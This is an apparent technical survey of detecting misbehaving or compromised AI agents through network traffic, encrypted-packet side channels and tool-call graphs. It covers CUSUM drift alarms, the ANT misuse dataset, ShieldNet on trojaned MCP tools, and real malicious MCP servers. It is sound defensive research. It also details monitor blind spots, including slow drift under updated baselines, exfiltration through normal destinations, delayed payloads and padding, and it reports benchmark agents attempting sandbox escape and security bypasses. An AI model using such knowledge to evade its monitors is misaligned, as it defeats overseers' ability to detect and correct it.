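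| Hour after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New domains | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Running total S | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

None of these hours would stand out on its own. If new domains arrive independently at random (a Poisson process), the hourly count has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7. An alert threshold four standard deviations above the mean would require about 10 new domains in a single hour. The running total also helps an investigator find when the change began. The usual estimate is the last time the total was zero.

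A higher h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Under the same random arrivals, an unchanged agent would trigger a false alarm about once every 700 hours, or once a month if it ran continuously. Raising h to 12 would make false alarms roughly nine times rarer but lengthen the average delay to about 12 hours. In practice, false alarms would probably be more frequent, because one search can send an agent to many new sites at once. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that any given rate of false alarms has a theoretical minimum average delay, which Page's test approaches as false alarms become rare. But that result assumes the defender knows what both normal and changed traffic look like.

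Smaller changes take longer to detect. With the settings above, the total doesn't trend upward when the rate rises from 3 to 4 new domains an hour, so it crosses the threshold only through random fluctuations, which takes about a day.

The baseline may also change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn, drift or face inputs that adapt to them, and that a change may come from the model, its tools or its users. Updating the baseline regularly avoids false alarms after legitimate changes, but can hide gradual ones. Suppose the agent's rate of new domains per hour rises by 0.1 each week, and the defender recalculates m each week from the previous week's traffic. After 20 weeks the rate has risen from 3 to 5, but it has never been much more than 0.1 above m, so the test has had almost no excess to add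 up. Comparing the agent with its original baseline as well as a recent one would reveal the rise.

Settings chosen for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed rules for detecting drift in conversations with GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum rule found 6 of 18 drifting conversations with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A simpler threshold rule found 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted. The paper measured dialogue, not network traffic, but an organisation that switches its agents to a new model should expect a similar problem until it has collected a new baseline.

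### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why working networks rarely used anomaly detection despite many years of research on it. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, argues that machine learning is poorly suited to the task. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, as a spam filter does after training on both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector, however, is trained only on normal traffic and must treat anything unlike it as suspect.

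That matters more because, as Sommer and Paxson point out, normal traffic varies greatly in volume, connection length and mix of applications, even within one network. Mistakes also do more harm than they would in a system that recommends books, because every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Finally, an anomaly detector reports that something is unusual, but an operator needs to know whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. They advised researchers, without dismissing anomaly detection as useless, to choose a narrow, well-understood target and to work out why a detector flags what it does.

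A narrow agent comes close to such a target. The invoice agent contacts the same two services all day, while a person doing the same job would also read the news and follow links from colleagues. An operator can also record the agent's normal traffic before deployment by running it on a thousand sample invoices, which is hardly possible with an employee. An open-ended research agent has to visit unfamiliar sites, so a baseline of total upload volume or of connections to internal machines may be more useful than one of destinations.

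A detector's mistakes do not become less harmful just because the traffic comes from agents. The semantic gap also remains, but an operator may be able to narrow it. An agent usually has a written task, so an analyst can compare an unusual connection with what the user asked for. With a human employee, the analyst would often have to guess the purpose. The comparison helps only with traffic that a detector has flagged, so the analyst never sees harmful actions that look normal, such as a drifting agent's trades through its usual broker.

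### Measurements of agent baselines

Recent tests give some support to the distinction between narrow and open-ended work, though they mostly use tool-call records or application logs instead of packets. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds a profile of normal behaviour from an agent's past tool calls and checks new runs against it. According to Zavrak, it scored above 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. It needs a labelled template for each scenario, which is practical for an agent with a few set jobs but much less so for one that takes any request.

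*Agent-Sentry* (2026) extends allowlists from destinations to actions. It records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's prompt or an untrusted web page, and blocks actions that do not fit known legitimate runs. If an invoice agent normally takes the payee's account number from a trusted vendor record, a payment using a number from an incoming email would stand out even if it went to the usual bank. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites results in which *Agent-Sentry* stopped 94.3% of successful injections in two benchmarks but also interrupted 4.9% of benign runs. *Agent-Sentry* also labels individual actions as injected or legitimate to help its classifier distinguish them, so these results do not show how well a baseline of normal behaviour would work alone.

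In Zavrak's tests, the classifier without access to content scored an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only about 0.64 on tasks that were new to it. Zavrak concludes that the classifier had memorised which tools each task used instead of learning what attacks look like. The higher score is therefore a poor guide to performance even for an agent that repeats familiar tasks, and the lower score suggests that monitoring an open-ended agent from such data would be unreliable. The classifier also had the advantage of training on labelled attacks, which a model built only from normal traffic would not have.

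A baseline can become outdated even when the agent's job stays the same. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for groups of cooperating agents, tested its detector after one of the agents was changed. The detector still found 90% of the anomalies but also flagged 27% of normal runs. Developers often update agents with new models, instructions and tools, and each update may require the operator to collect new samples of normal traffic and retrain the detector. An allowlist is easier to keep accurate, because an agent with a new model often still needs the same destinations.

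## What encrypted traffic reveals about an agent's work

A monitor that cannot decrypt an agent's requests can still record each packet's timing, direction and size. Researchers have tried to infer from these alone which agent is running, which model it calls, what kind of task it is doing and whether the task is malicious. This is called side-channel inference because it relies on side effects of communication instead of the content.

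### Why patterns survive encryption

Routers need readable addresses to deliver packets, so encryption leaves the direction of each packet visible. Anyone recording the packets can also note when they arrive. Size survives because encryption barely changes the length of a message. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. Some ciphers also round the result up to a multiple of a fixed block, such as 16 bytes.

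Size is especially revealing for language models, which write a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it. If the fixed parts of each message total 100 bytes, messages of 103, 105 and 107 bytes contain tokens of 3, 5 and 7 characters. Many phrases fit those lengths, but a longer sequence rules out most of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

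An agent's traffic also has larger patterns that vary with its task. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic between agents on ChatGPT and a script simulating people's browsers. A web search produced one burst of traffic for retrieval and another for the summary. An image request produced some text, a wait and then a large burst. Ordinary conversation produced a fairly even stream.

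Their system, AgentPrint, learns such patterns from labelled recordings. It divides each recording into 1,800 equal time windows and counts the packets and bytes travelling each way in each window, which turns any recording into 7,200 numbers. A few windows from a made-up image request might look like this:

| Window | Packets out | Bytes out | Packets in | Bytes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (request) | 5 | 4,100 | 3 | 600 |
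| 12 (text reply) | 9 | 700 | 24 | 5,200 |
| 40 (waiting) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 (image) | 60 | 3,900 | 980 | 1,350,000 |

During training, a neural network receives these numbers with the correct label for each recording, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels. The researchers then test it on recordings it has not seen. They don't have to specify which pattern identifies an image request, but they also can't easily tell whether the network has learned the pattern they had in mind or a quirk of how they made the recordings.

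### Identifying the agent and the model

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint on 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and publish for tasks such as drawing diagrams or searching the literature. On 7,311 recordings, it identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866, averaged over the 50 agents. Random guessing would score about 0.02. When the researchers added traffic from 166 agents outside the monitored set, the score fell to 0.848. Both scores used all the browser's traffic, including visits to sites the agents had linked to. With only the traffic to ChatGPT, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812.

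These agents' tools run on OpenAI's servers, so the recordings contain none of the tools' connections. An observer could still recognise many agents from the timing and volume of their replies, which might help an organisation find employees using an unapproved agent. But the test conditions made recognition easier, because the researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's special functions, excluded agents without such functions and discarded short text-only conversations. They also assumed that a user talks to one agent at a time.

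In a September 2026 benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tried to identify the model instead. They ran ten small open-weight models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times per prompt, for a total of 60,000 interactions. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the average of its recall for each model), compared with 10% for guessing. The most useful features described bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in one direction. In a smaller test on prompts the classifier hadn't been trained on, burst features alone scored 94.2%, compared with 95.7% for all 168 features.

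Two of the ten models shared the same underlying neural network, but one had been trained further in scientific reasoning. The classifier could still tell them apart, so the fingerprint must reflect more than the architecture. Pouryousef and colleagues think it reflects the whole serving system, including how a model phrases its answers and how quickly the answers reach the user. A monitor might therefore notice when an agent switches to an unapproved model, but it might also raise the same alarm after a routine change to the provider's software.

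The result may not transfer to large commercial services, which run many models on shared infrastructure. The classifier also only had to distinguish between models it had seen in training. Accuracy fell to 92.2% when the number of models rose to 20. In another test, rewording the prompts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

The benchmark also includes traffic from teams of two to five agents, all using the same model, doing ten kinds of work, such as fixing bugs and analysing contracts. Some teams had a central planner, while in others the agents all talked to one another. A classifier given every agent's traffic to the model identified the kind of work about 85% of the time. Given only one agent's traffic, it was right 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. When the classifier was trained on one arrangement and tested on the other, its accuracy fell from 83%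 to 52%. Reorganising a team could therefore make a classifier much less reliable even if the agents' work stays the same.

A classifier can easily learn to rely on prompt length instead of recognising the task itself. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to distinguish six categories of prompt, including summarisation and mathematics. Using only the size and timing of the request gave 51.7% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing, largely because some categories had much longer prompts. A classifier that relied on this difference might misclassify a request to summarise a short text. The researchers therefore used only the replies, which still gave 67.4% accuracy.

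### ANT's test of misuse

Knowing an agent's identity or task doesn't reveal whether it is misbehaving. ANT, the dataset by Li and colleagues, is a more direct test because it includes agents carrying out abusive tasks. It contains 3,114 episodes, each a complete run of a task. Five combinations of agent software and model worked on 20 tasks in five scenarios:

| Scenario | Examples | Episodes | In test set |
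|---|---|---|---|
| Computational artifact engineering | Fixing bugs, reviewing code, analysing data | 516 | 35 |
| General knowledge question answering | Answering questions from web searches | 1,014 | 72 |
| Scientific evidence assessment | Checking claims against papers | 853 | 60 |
| Interactive application operation | Shopping on a test site, booking trains | 315 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity misuse | Writing attack code, escaping a sandbox, attacking a website | 416 | 20 |

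Li and colleagues matched packets to steps in the session logs, which gave 40,049 segments. A DeepSeek model read the logs and named the action in each segment, such as "file reading" or "SQL injection", an attack on a website's database. The researchers then grouped 3,295 different names into 47 types of action. The classifiers received the direction, timing and length of the packets. The researchers masked the IP addresses so that a classifier could not memorise which server went with which task. A real defender would have the addresses and might do better.

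Of the 13 classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, five judge individual flows and then combine the verdicts for the episode. The other eight come from research on website fingerprinting and examine the packets of the whole episode together. All 13 scored above 90% accuracy at identifying misuse, but seven found fewer than half of the 20 malicious episodes. The table compares some of the classifiers with a detector that never raises an alarm:

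| Detector | Accuracy | Malicious episodes found | Benign episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that never raises an alarm | 90.4% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| AWF | 90.4% | 3 of 20 | 3 of 189 |
| YaTC | 92.8% | 5 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 189 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 189 |

AWF correctly flagged three episodes and wrongly flagged three, so it is exactly as accurate as a detector that never raises an alarm. Accuracy may also have affected the training, because the researchers generally kept whichever version of each classifier was most accurate on a validation set, and chose how to combine verdicts on individual flows in the same way. When most episodes are benign, selecting for accuracy favours a detector that rarely raises an alarm. None of the five flow classifiers raised a false alarm, but none found more than 30% of the misuse. A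 lower alarm threshold might have found more, so these scores may underestimate how much evidence the traffic contains.

Four flow classifiers, including YaTC and TFusion, found nearly all the web attacks but none of the malicious code generation or sandbox evasion. Each detected five or six of the 20 malicious episodes, which implies that only about six of the 20 were web attacks.

Encryption hid the code, but the classifiers' scores may also have been lowered by how they combine verdicts. Three of the four used a majority vote, so a few suspicious flows would be outvoted by many ordinary calls to the model. The classifiers that did relatively well on all three abusive tasks came from website fingerprinting and look at the whole episode. According to Li and colleagues, the main visible differences from normal coding were repeated attempts to bypass security, additional model calls and changes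 of strategy. These differences appear over the course of a run, so a detector that examines one connection at a time would tend to miss them.

### Recognising scenarios and actions

A classifier could help a defender even without detecting misuse, by showing that an agent assigned to answer questions had started operating a website. The 13 classifiers identified the five scenarios with accuracies from 0.431 to 0.727, compared with 0.344 for always guessing the most common scenario. Overall, they labelled 35.1% of scientific evidence episodes as general question answering. Both tasks involve searching, reading and writing an answer, and the model's provider accounted for almost the same share of traffic in each.

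Traffic to the model's provider was the most useful part of the recording. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points when Li and colleagues retrained eight classifiers on model calls alone, and fell by 4.3 points when they removed the model calls and kept everything else. A monitor that treats the approved provider as harmless and ignores this traffic would discard much of the evidence about what the agent is doing.

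Individual actions were harder to recognise. Eight classifiers sorted 2,101 segments into the 47 types of action, with accuracies from 0.355 to 0.462. Labelling every segment "search" would have given an accuracy of about 0.25. The ten most common types made up 72% of the segments but over 91% of each classifier's correct labels.

Some of the actions that matter most to a defender are rare in the test set, which contained only two segments labelled as bypass attempts, five as exploit attempts and eight as sandbox probing. That is too few to estimate how reliably traffic reveals these actions, whatever the overall accuracy.

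Some of the apparent errors may also come from the labels, because the boundaries between action types are fairly arbitrary. When the researchers repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the results agreed only moderately, with a score of about 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier could correctly detect that an agent was retrieving information and still be marked wrong because it predicted "search" when the label was "browser fetch".

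### Learning the task instead of the misuse

ANT's design does not show what the successful classifiers learned. Li and colleagues split the episodes at random within each task, so every malicious task in the test set also appeared in training. A classifier could score well by recognising the three malicious tasks, without learning anything they share with other misuse.

For example, all the website attacks targeted OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice site running in an isolated environment. A classifier might have learned traffic patterns specific to Juice Shop's pages or to that environment. It might then miss an attack on a different site, or flag a developer's agent that was legitimately testing Juice Shop. The dataset includes ordinary programming to compare with malicious code generation, but no authorised security testing to compare with the web attacks.

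Repeated runs make the problem worse. The 3,114 episodes came from 659 task instances, an average of almost five runs each, so the random split probably put runs of the same instance into both the training and test sets. Zavrak's classifier of tool-call logs did much worse on tasks that weren't in its training data, and packet classifiers might too.

A stronger test would be to train a classifier on some abusive tasks, such as web attacks and malicious code, and evaluate it on one left out of training, such as sandbox evasion. If the classifier still found most of the evasion episodes, it would probably have learned something more general about misuse.

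The test set is also small. Deep Fingerprinting's recall of 17 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%, and FlowLens's recall of 4 out of 20 has an interval of about 8% to 42%. Deep Fingerprinting is very likely the better detector on these tasks, but the test can't reliably rank detectors that differ by one or two hits. Results for individual tasks are even less certain. If about 14 of the malicious episodes were not web attacks, a detector that could find 15% of such episodes would still miss all 14 about one time in ten. These calculations assume that the episodes are independent, but they come from only three tasks, so the real uncertainty about other kinds of misuse is greater.

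### The privacy cost

Li and colleagues want administrators to be able to audit agents without inspecting private content. But inferring an agent's task from encrypted traffic may also reveal private information, and an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could use the same classifier equally well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use such methods to learn what users are doing.

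McDonald and Bar Or showed how precise this inference can be. They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 of the phrasings for testing. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a detector goes from finding few of the target conversations to finding all of them. The best classifier exceeded 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores varied between services, with a low of 71% for one of Amazon's models.

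Agents can expose more than chatbots because they also visit websites. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on the user's own machine and visit 70 to 140 domains per query. An agent researching reproductive health, for example, might visit clinics, medical sites and support forums in quick succession. From the domains and the timing of the visits, an attacker's model recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the user's prompt, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, it inferred up to 19 of 32 traits of invented users. The attack assumes the observer can see domain names, which encrypted DNS together with Encrypted Client Hello would often hide.

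The evidence that observers can profile people's occupations is limited. Zhang and colleagues report that the right occupational category was among their system's top three guesses for 69.1% of real users, but they did not record these people's traffic. They asked 49 participants which agents they would use at work, then simulated errors in identifying those agents. Managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49, so always guessing those three categories would have scored 67%. The system did better on simulated users in jobs suited to language models, scoring 73.9% when the three largest categories covered about 52%.

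An employer that records only packet sizes and timing can still learn sensitive things about its employees. An employee might ask a work agent about an illness or a legal dispute, and the kind of classifier that recognises tasks could also be trained to recognise those topics.

### Padding and the monitor

Providers can protect users by making messages harder to tell apart. If a service pads every message to a multiple of 32 bytes, the earlier messages of 103, 105 and 107 bytes all become 128 bytes. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each streamed message. Providers can also send several tokens together or insert dummy packets.

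These measures reduced the attack's success without stopping it:

| Defence | Model tested | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's service | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens (simulated) | GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's service | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy packets (simulated) | GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's service | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o-mini, and grouping tokens worked much better for most other models. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks, though better attacks could bring it back. Stronger protection has high overhead. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) cites a defence called Tamaraw that sharply reduces attackers' accuracy but increases delay by 78% and bandwidth by 135%. It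 argues that designers should therefore minimise leakage within a fixed limit on overhead, such as 10% extra bandwidth, instead of trying to eliminate it.

Users of web-browsing agents can also hide real visits among decoys or have the agent use fewer, more general sites. Jeong and colleagues found that such measures made their attacks 29% less effective on average, with little effect on the agent's usefulness. But a monitor looking for unfamiliar destinations would also have to deal with the decoys.

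Padding that hides a user's topic from an eavesdropper also hides it from a defender who has only the encrypted packets. Light padding would mainly affect classifiers that depend on small differences in size. AgentPrint worked on live ChatGPT traffic even though, according to Zhang and colleagues, major providers had already begun grouping and padding tokens. A few extra bytes per message would not hide an upload of hundreds of megabytes. Sending packets at a constant rate would hide much more, including the pauses and bursts that most of these classifiers rely on.

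An organisation can avoid some of this conflict by recording unpadded traffic. A tool-call gateway records requests before they reach the network, and a decrypting proxy can remove the random text that providers add. The organisation could then pad whatever leaves its network, which would reveal less to outsiders without limiting its own monitor. However, the gateway and the proxy both read the content, which ANT's approach was meant to avoid.

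## Detectors that read decrypted requests and tool calls

A detector that can read an agent's requests can check whether they fit the agent's task. If a user asks for the time in Kolkata, for example, there is no obvious reason for the agent's machine to download a router's settings. The largest test of this approach involves compromised tools, which can do harm without changing the agent's transcript.

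### Compromised tools outside the laboratory

The security company Koi found the first known malicious MCP server in 2025. The server, a package called postmark-mcp, let agents send email through the Postmark service and worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that put a hidden recipient on every email. iTnews' *First malicious MCP server for AI found* reports that this code arrived only two days after the package's first release. It also reports that Postmark's owner confirmed the attack and said the company had nothing to do with the package. Koi estimated that the package leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on guesses about how many organisations used it and how much email each one sent.

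A tool's code can also change without anyone choosing a new version. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests at Corelight, a network security company. An administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server, but the launcher re-fetched the packages the server depends on whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of packages, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version. Inspecting a tool at installation is therefore weak evidence about the code it will run a month later.

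Monitoring the tool while it runs avoids that problem. *MCP04:2025*, guidance from the software security organisation OWASP, advises defenders to look for plugins that contact unknown domains. This would reveal some attacks. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), published in November 2026, describes an extension that gathered information about the user's machine and then tried to open an outbound tunnel through which an outsider could connect to the machine.

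### How ShieldNet turns traffic into a verdict

Yuan and colleagues built ShieldNet to detect altered tools from their network traffic. They assume the attacker controls the tool's code, whether by publishing a clone of a popular tool, taking over a maintainer's account or tampering with a package the tool depends on.

For each tool call, ShieldNet records every packet on the machine's network interface and sends web requests through a decrypting proxy. A program then reduces the packets to a list of events. Each event has the form

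e = (t, τ, src, dst, sport, dport, π, a)

where t is the time, τ the type of event, src and dst the two addresses, sport and dport the two ports, π the transport protocol and a any further details, such as the name in a DNS lookup. The types include DNS lookups, TLS handshakes, file transfers, remote logins and database connections.

The program then inserts the decrypted web requests and responses into the list by timestamp. It keeps the packet events too, because replacing them could remove packets that belonged to another request. It writes each event as a line of text and gives the list to a language model, along with short descriptions of the known attacks. The model must answer with the name of one attack or the word "benign".

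The model is Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough, at 0.6 billion parameters, to run on a single graphics card. Before training, it flagged 94% of benign tools. Yuan and colleagues trained it on labelled event lists by minimising the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y for the list x. This penalises confident wrong answers much more than uncertain ones.

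One of their examples is a tool that returns the current time but also copies the configuration of a network device. The trace below is shortened and has descriptions in place of the addresses. SNMP is a protocol for managing equipment such as routers.

```
[1]    22:58:45  HTTP_REQ   agent > model provider   POST, request for the time in Kolkata
[2]    22:58:45  HTTP_RESP  model provider > agent   200, call to get_current_time
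[3]              SNMP_REQ   tool > network device, port 161
[4]              SNMP_RESP  network device > tool
                 (dozens more SNMP requests and responses)
[124]  22:59:01  HTTP_REQ   agent > model provider   POST, output of the tool
[125]  22:59:02  HTTP_RESP  model provider > agent   200, final answer
```

ShieldNet labeled the attack correctly. GPT-4.1 missed the SNMP traffic between the request and the answer, and labeled the run benign because the user had asked for the time and received it.

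ShieldNet's classifier can read much of the conversation, because the decrypted model calls in this trace contain the user's request, the tool call and the tool's answer. This makes ShieldNet more intrusive than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as relying only on network behaviour, without the tool's inputs and outputs.

### The benchmark and its main results

To test ShieldNet, Yuan and colleagues created MCPTrojanBench from 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools. They chose 29 types of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and had an AI coding agent insert them into the tools' code. Another agent then used the tools to carry out ordinary requests.

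To confirm that each attack ran, the researchers first had it send a recognisable signal. They removed the signal before recording the benchmark traffic so that a detector couldn't learn to look for it. They also picked the attacks' target addresses at random from a range that benign tools also contact. This produced 24,756 altered and 1,224 benign combinations of server, tool and attack. They trained ShieldNet on 30 of the servers and tested it on the other 109.

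The table shows results per tool, where a tool counts as flagged if the detector flags any of its runs. The share of altered tools found is calculated from the published balanced accuracy and false positive rate.

| Detector | Evidence | Altered tools found | Benign tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Agent's transcript | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.050 |
| Suricata | Network traffic | 3.2% | 0% | 0.062 |
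| Safe-NID | Network traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.974 |
| GPT-4.1 | Network traffic | 84.6% | 34.4% | 0.908 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Network traffic | 80.8% | 28.4% | 0.886 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Network traffic | 82.5% | 26.5% | 0.897 |
| ShieldNet | Network traffic | 99.6% | 2.2% | 0.998 |

When ShieldNet classified each run separately, it had an F1 of 0.995 and a false positive rate of 0.8%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had false positive rates of about 13%.

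F1 is a misleading measure here because about 95% of the cases are malicious. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.95, so its F1 is

2 × 0.95 × 1 / (0.95 + 1) = 0.974

Safe-NID, a neural network for intrusion detection, scored 0.974 by flagging every tool. ShieldNet scored only slightly higher, at 0.998, but wrongly flagged just 22 of 992 benign tools.

The transcript monitors scored poorly because the test used altered tools that leave the transcript unchanged. The comparison with frontier models is more informative because these models received the same event lists as ShieldNet. They recognised attacks with distinctive traffic, such as bursts of lookups for random domain names, but almost never identified encrypted exfiltration, which resembles an agent's ordinary calls to its model.

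Most of the frontier models' false alarms came from routine Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) traffic, which machines on a local network use to find one another. The models misclassified it as an attacker mapping the network, and each did so on 23–28% of benign tools. ShieldNet had learned from its training data that such traffic was normal in the test environment, but the frontier models had no examples of normal traffic. They may therefore have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar with this network. ShieldNet might need retraining to work as well in an office with different background traffic.

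Most of ShieldNet's false alarms came from tools that exchange data with outside services, such as advertising platforms and social networks. The tools' legitimate uploads looked like exfiltration, and their bursts of new connections looked like a search for other machines. Yuan and colleagues suggest giving the detector a separate allowlist of expected outside services for each server.

ShieldNet depends heavily on decryption. In an ablation without it, the false positive rate per tool rose from 2.3% to 89.7%, because the agent's own encrypted calls to its model became indistinguishable from encrypted theft. The classifiers that Li and colleagues tested on encrypted traffic raised far fewer false alarms, but they used the size and timing of packets over a whole run and looked for a different kind of misbehaviour. The ablation result is therefore specific to ShieldNet's method and doesn't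 show that encrypted traffic is useless for finding altered tools. The ablation also removed all the decrypted content at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the tools' requests and how much from the model calls.

### Unfamiliar servers and attacks

Yuan and colleagues excluded 17 categories of server, including search and translation, from the training data. ShieldNet's F1 on these categories was 0.998, and its false positive rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% on the categories it was trained on. The signs of an attack apparently didn't depend much on the server's purpose.

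They also kept three types of attack out of training, and ShieldNet detected these with F1 scores from 0.949 to 0.982. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to ShieldNet learning what benign traffic looks like and flagging any activity that doesn't fit. But it usually labelled the new attacks as their closest relatives in the training data, which suggests that it detected them by their similarity to known attacks. For example, it labelled one attack as port knocking, which MITRE classes as a subtype of that attack. Leaving out whole families of related attacks would better test whether ShieldNet can detect something truly new.

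### Delay and overhead

ShieldNet can also run while a tool is still working. After every Δ new events, it takes the most recent W events and classifies them as if they were a complete trace. It raises an alert as soon as it judges any of these windows to be malicious. Yuan and colleagues tried three settings on 2,603 benign and 2,900 malicious traces:

| Window W | New events Δ | Recall | False positive rate | Average delay after the attack finished |
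|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99.4% | 2.9% | 5.8 seconds |
| 50 | 25 | 99.6% | 10.1% | 2.7 seconds |
| 30 | 15 | 99.7% | 16.5% | 0.4 seconds |

Smaller windows give faster alerts but more false ones, partly because the detector has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags each window with probability p, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a trace of n windows with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A trace of 300 events has five windows at the first setting and 19 at the last. With p = 1%, the chance of a false alarm rises from about 5% to 17%. Errors in overlapping windows are less independent, but a shorter window also gives the classifier less context, which probably raises p.

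The researchers prefer the first setting. An alert six seconds after a theft is still useful because an operator could stop the agent from using the tool again. But the data from the first theft has already left. Preventing that loss would require holding back suspicious requests until the detector had judged them, and a false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work.

ShieldNet made a normal interaction with an agent take 21% longer. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 added 53% and 60% when they read the same traffic. Monitors that read only the transcript added about 11%, but they missed nearly every altered tool. ShieldNet classified a trace in about one second without sending the decrypted traffic to another company.

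These figures cover processing and classification but not recording. Bao and colleagues provide some evidence on recording, since their sensor slowed three tasks by at most about 3% with label tracking switched off. Reading the content seems to add little overhead compared with having a language model judge it.

### Attacks outside ShieldNet's test

Every altered tool in the benchmark carries out its attack each time the agent calls it. Yuan and colleagues leave delayed, conditional and slow attacks to future work. They also exclude tools that run on someone else's server and attacks with purely local effects. The benchmark therefore covers several of the real attacks only partly or not at all.

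The postmark-mcp attack added a hidden recipient on every call, probably without opening a second connection. The recipient was an extra field in the email, so the tool could send its usual request to Postmark, whose servers would then deliver the copy. ShieldNet adds decrypted events for ordinary web requests, but the method, host, path and status in those events could all look normal. A defender could detect this attack more directly by comparing the recipients in the agent's tool call with those in the decrypted request.

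In another campaign, reported in The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), criminals offered MCP servers for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The security company Apiiro ran one on an isolated Windows machine. The server downloaded an encrypted payload about 18 seconds after starting, before the agent had called any tool. A monitor that records only during tool calls would miss that download, so monitoring needs to begin when the server starts. Part of the malware then replaced cryptocurrency addresses that the user copied, which can happen without any network traffic.

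Pillar Security describes Deadbugz, a campaign of 23 malicious entries for MCP tools. Seventeen pointed to remote servers, so ShieldNet's tests have little bearing on most of the campaign.

The time tool example is also easier than many real cases, because telling the time doesn't require contacting a router. In the tests that Zorz describes, the MCP servers on one administrator's workstation made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the firewall. A malicious package inside one of those servers could contact the same equipment as the legitimate tool, so a detector would have to judge the requests rather than their destinations.

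### Tool-call sessions as graphs

ShieldNet looks for activity that the agent did not request, but a hijacked agent requests the harmful action through a tool call. In May 2026, Zavrak studied detectors for this kind of attack, using logs of tool calls instead of packets.

The method represents each session as a graph in which every tool call is a node. One kind of link joins each call to the next. Another joins two calls when text from the first call's response reappears in the later call's arguments. For example, if an agent reads a file and then emails some of its text, the two calls get a link for their order and may get another for the movement of data.

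Each node also has a list of numbers describing the call. In the content-blind version, these cover only the tool's name, argument fingerprint and response length. In the content-aware version, a small language model converts the arguments and the response into 384 numbers each, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A neural network combines each node's numbers with those of its neighbours, summarises the whole graph and classifies the session as benign or attacked.

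Zavrak tested these detectors mainly on RAS-Eval, a dataset with 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions covering 80 tasks. The attacks changed the arguments of tool calls, their responses or both. The table gives the AUROC of one type of graph network:

| Information about each call | Same tasks in training and test | New tasks in test |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, argument fingerprint, response length | 0.898 | 0.640 |
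| Content of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The content-aware detector lost less when the tasks were new, but even its score fell by about ten points.

For these attacks, the content of the calls was much more informative than their order. On new tasks, the best graph network, which used the links between calls, scored 0.917, only slightly higher than the 0.896 of a neural network that ignored them. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.975 using only the average and maximum of the content numbers across the session.

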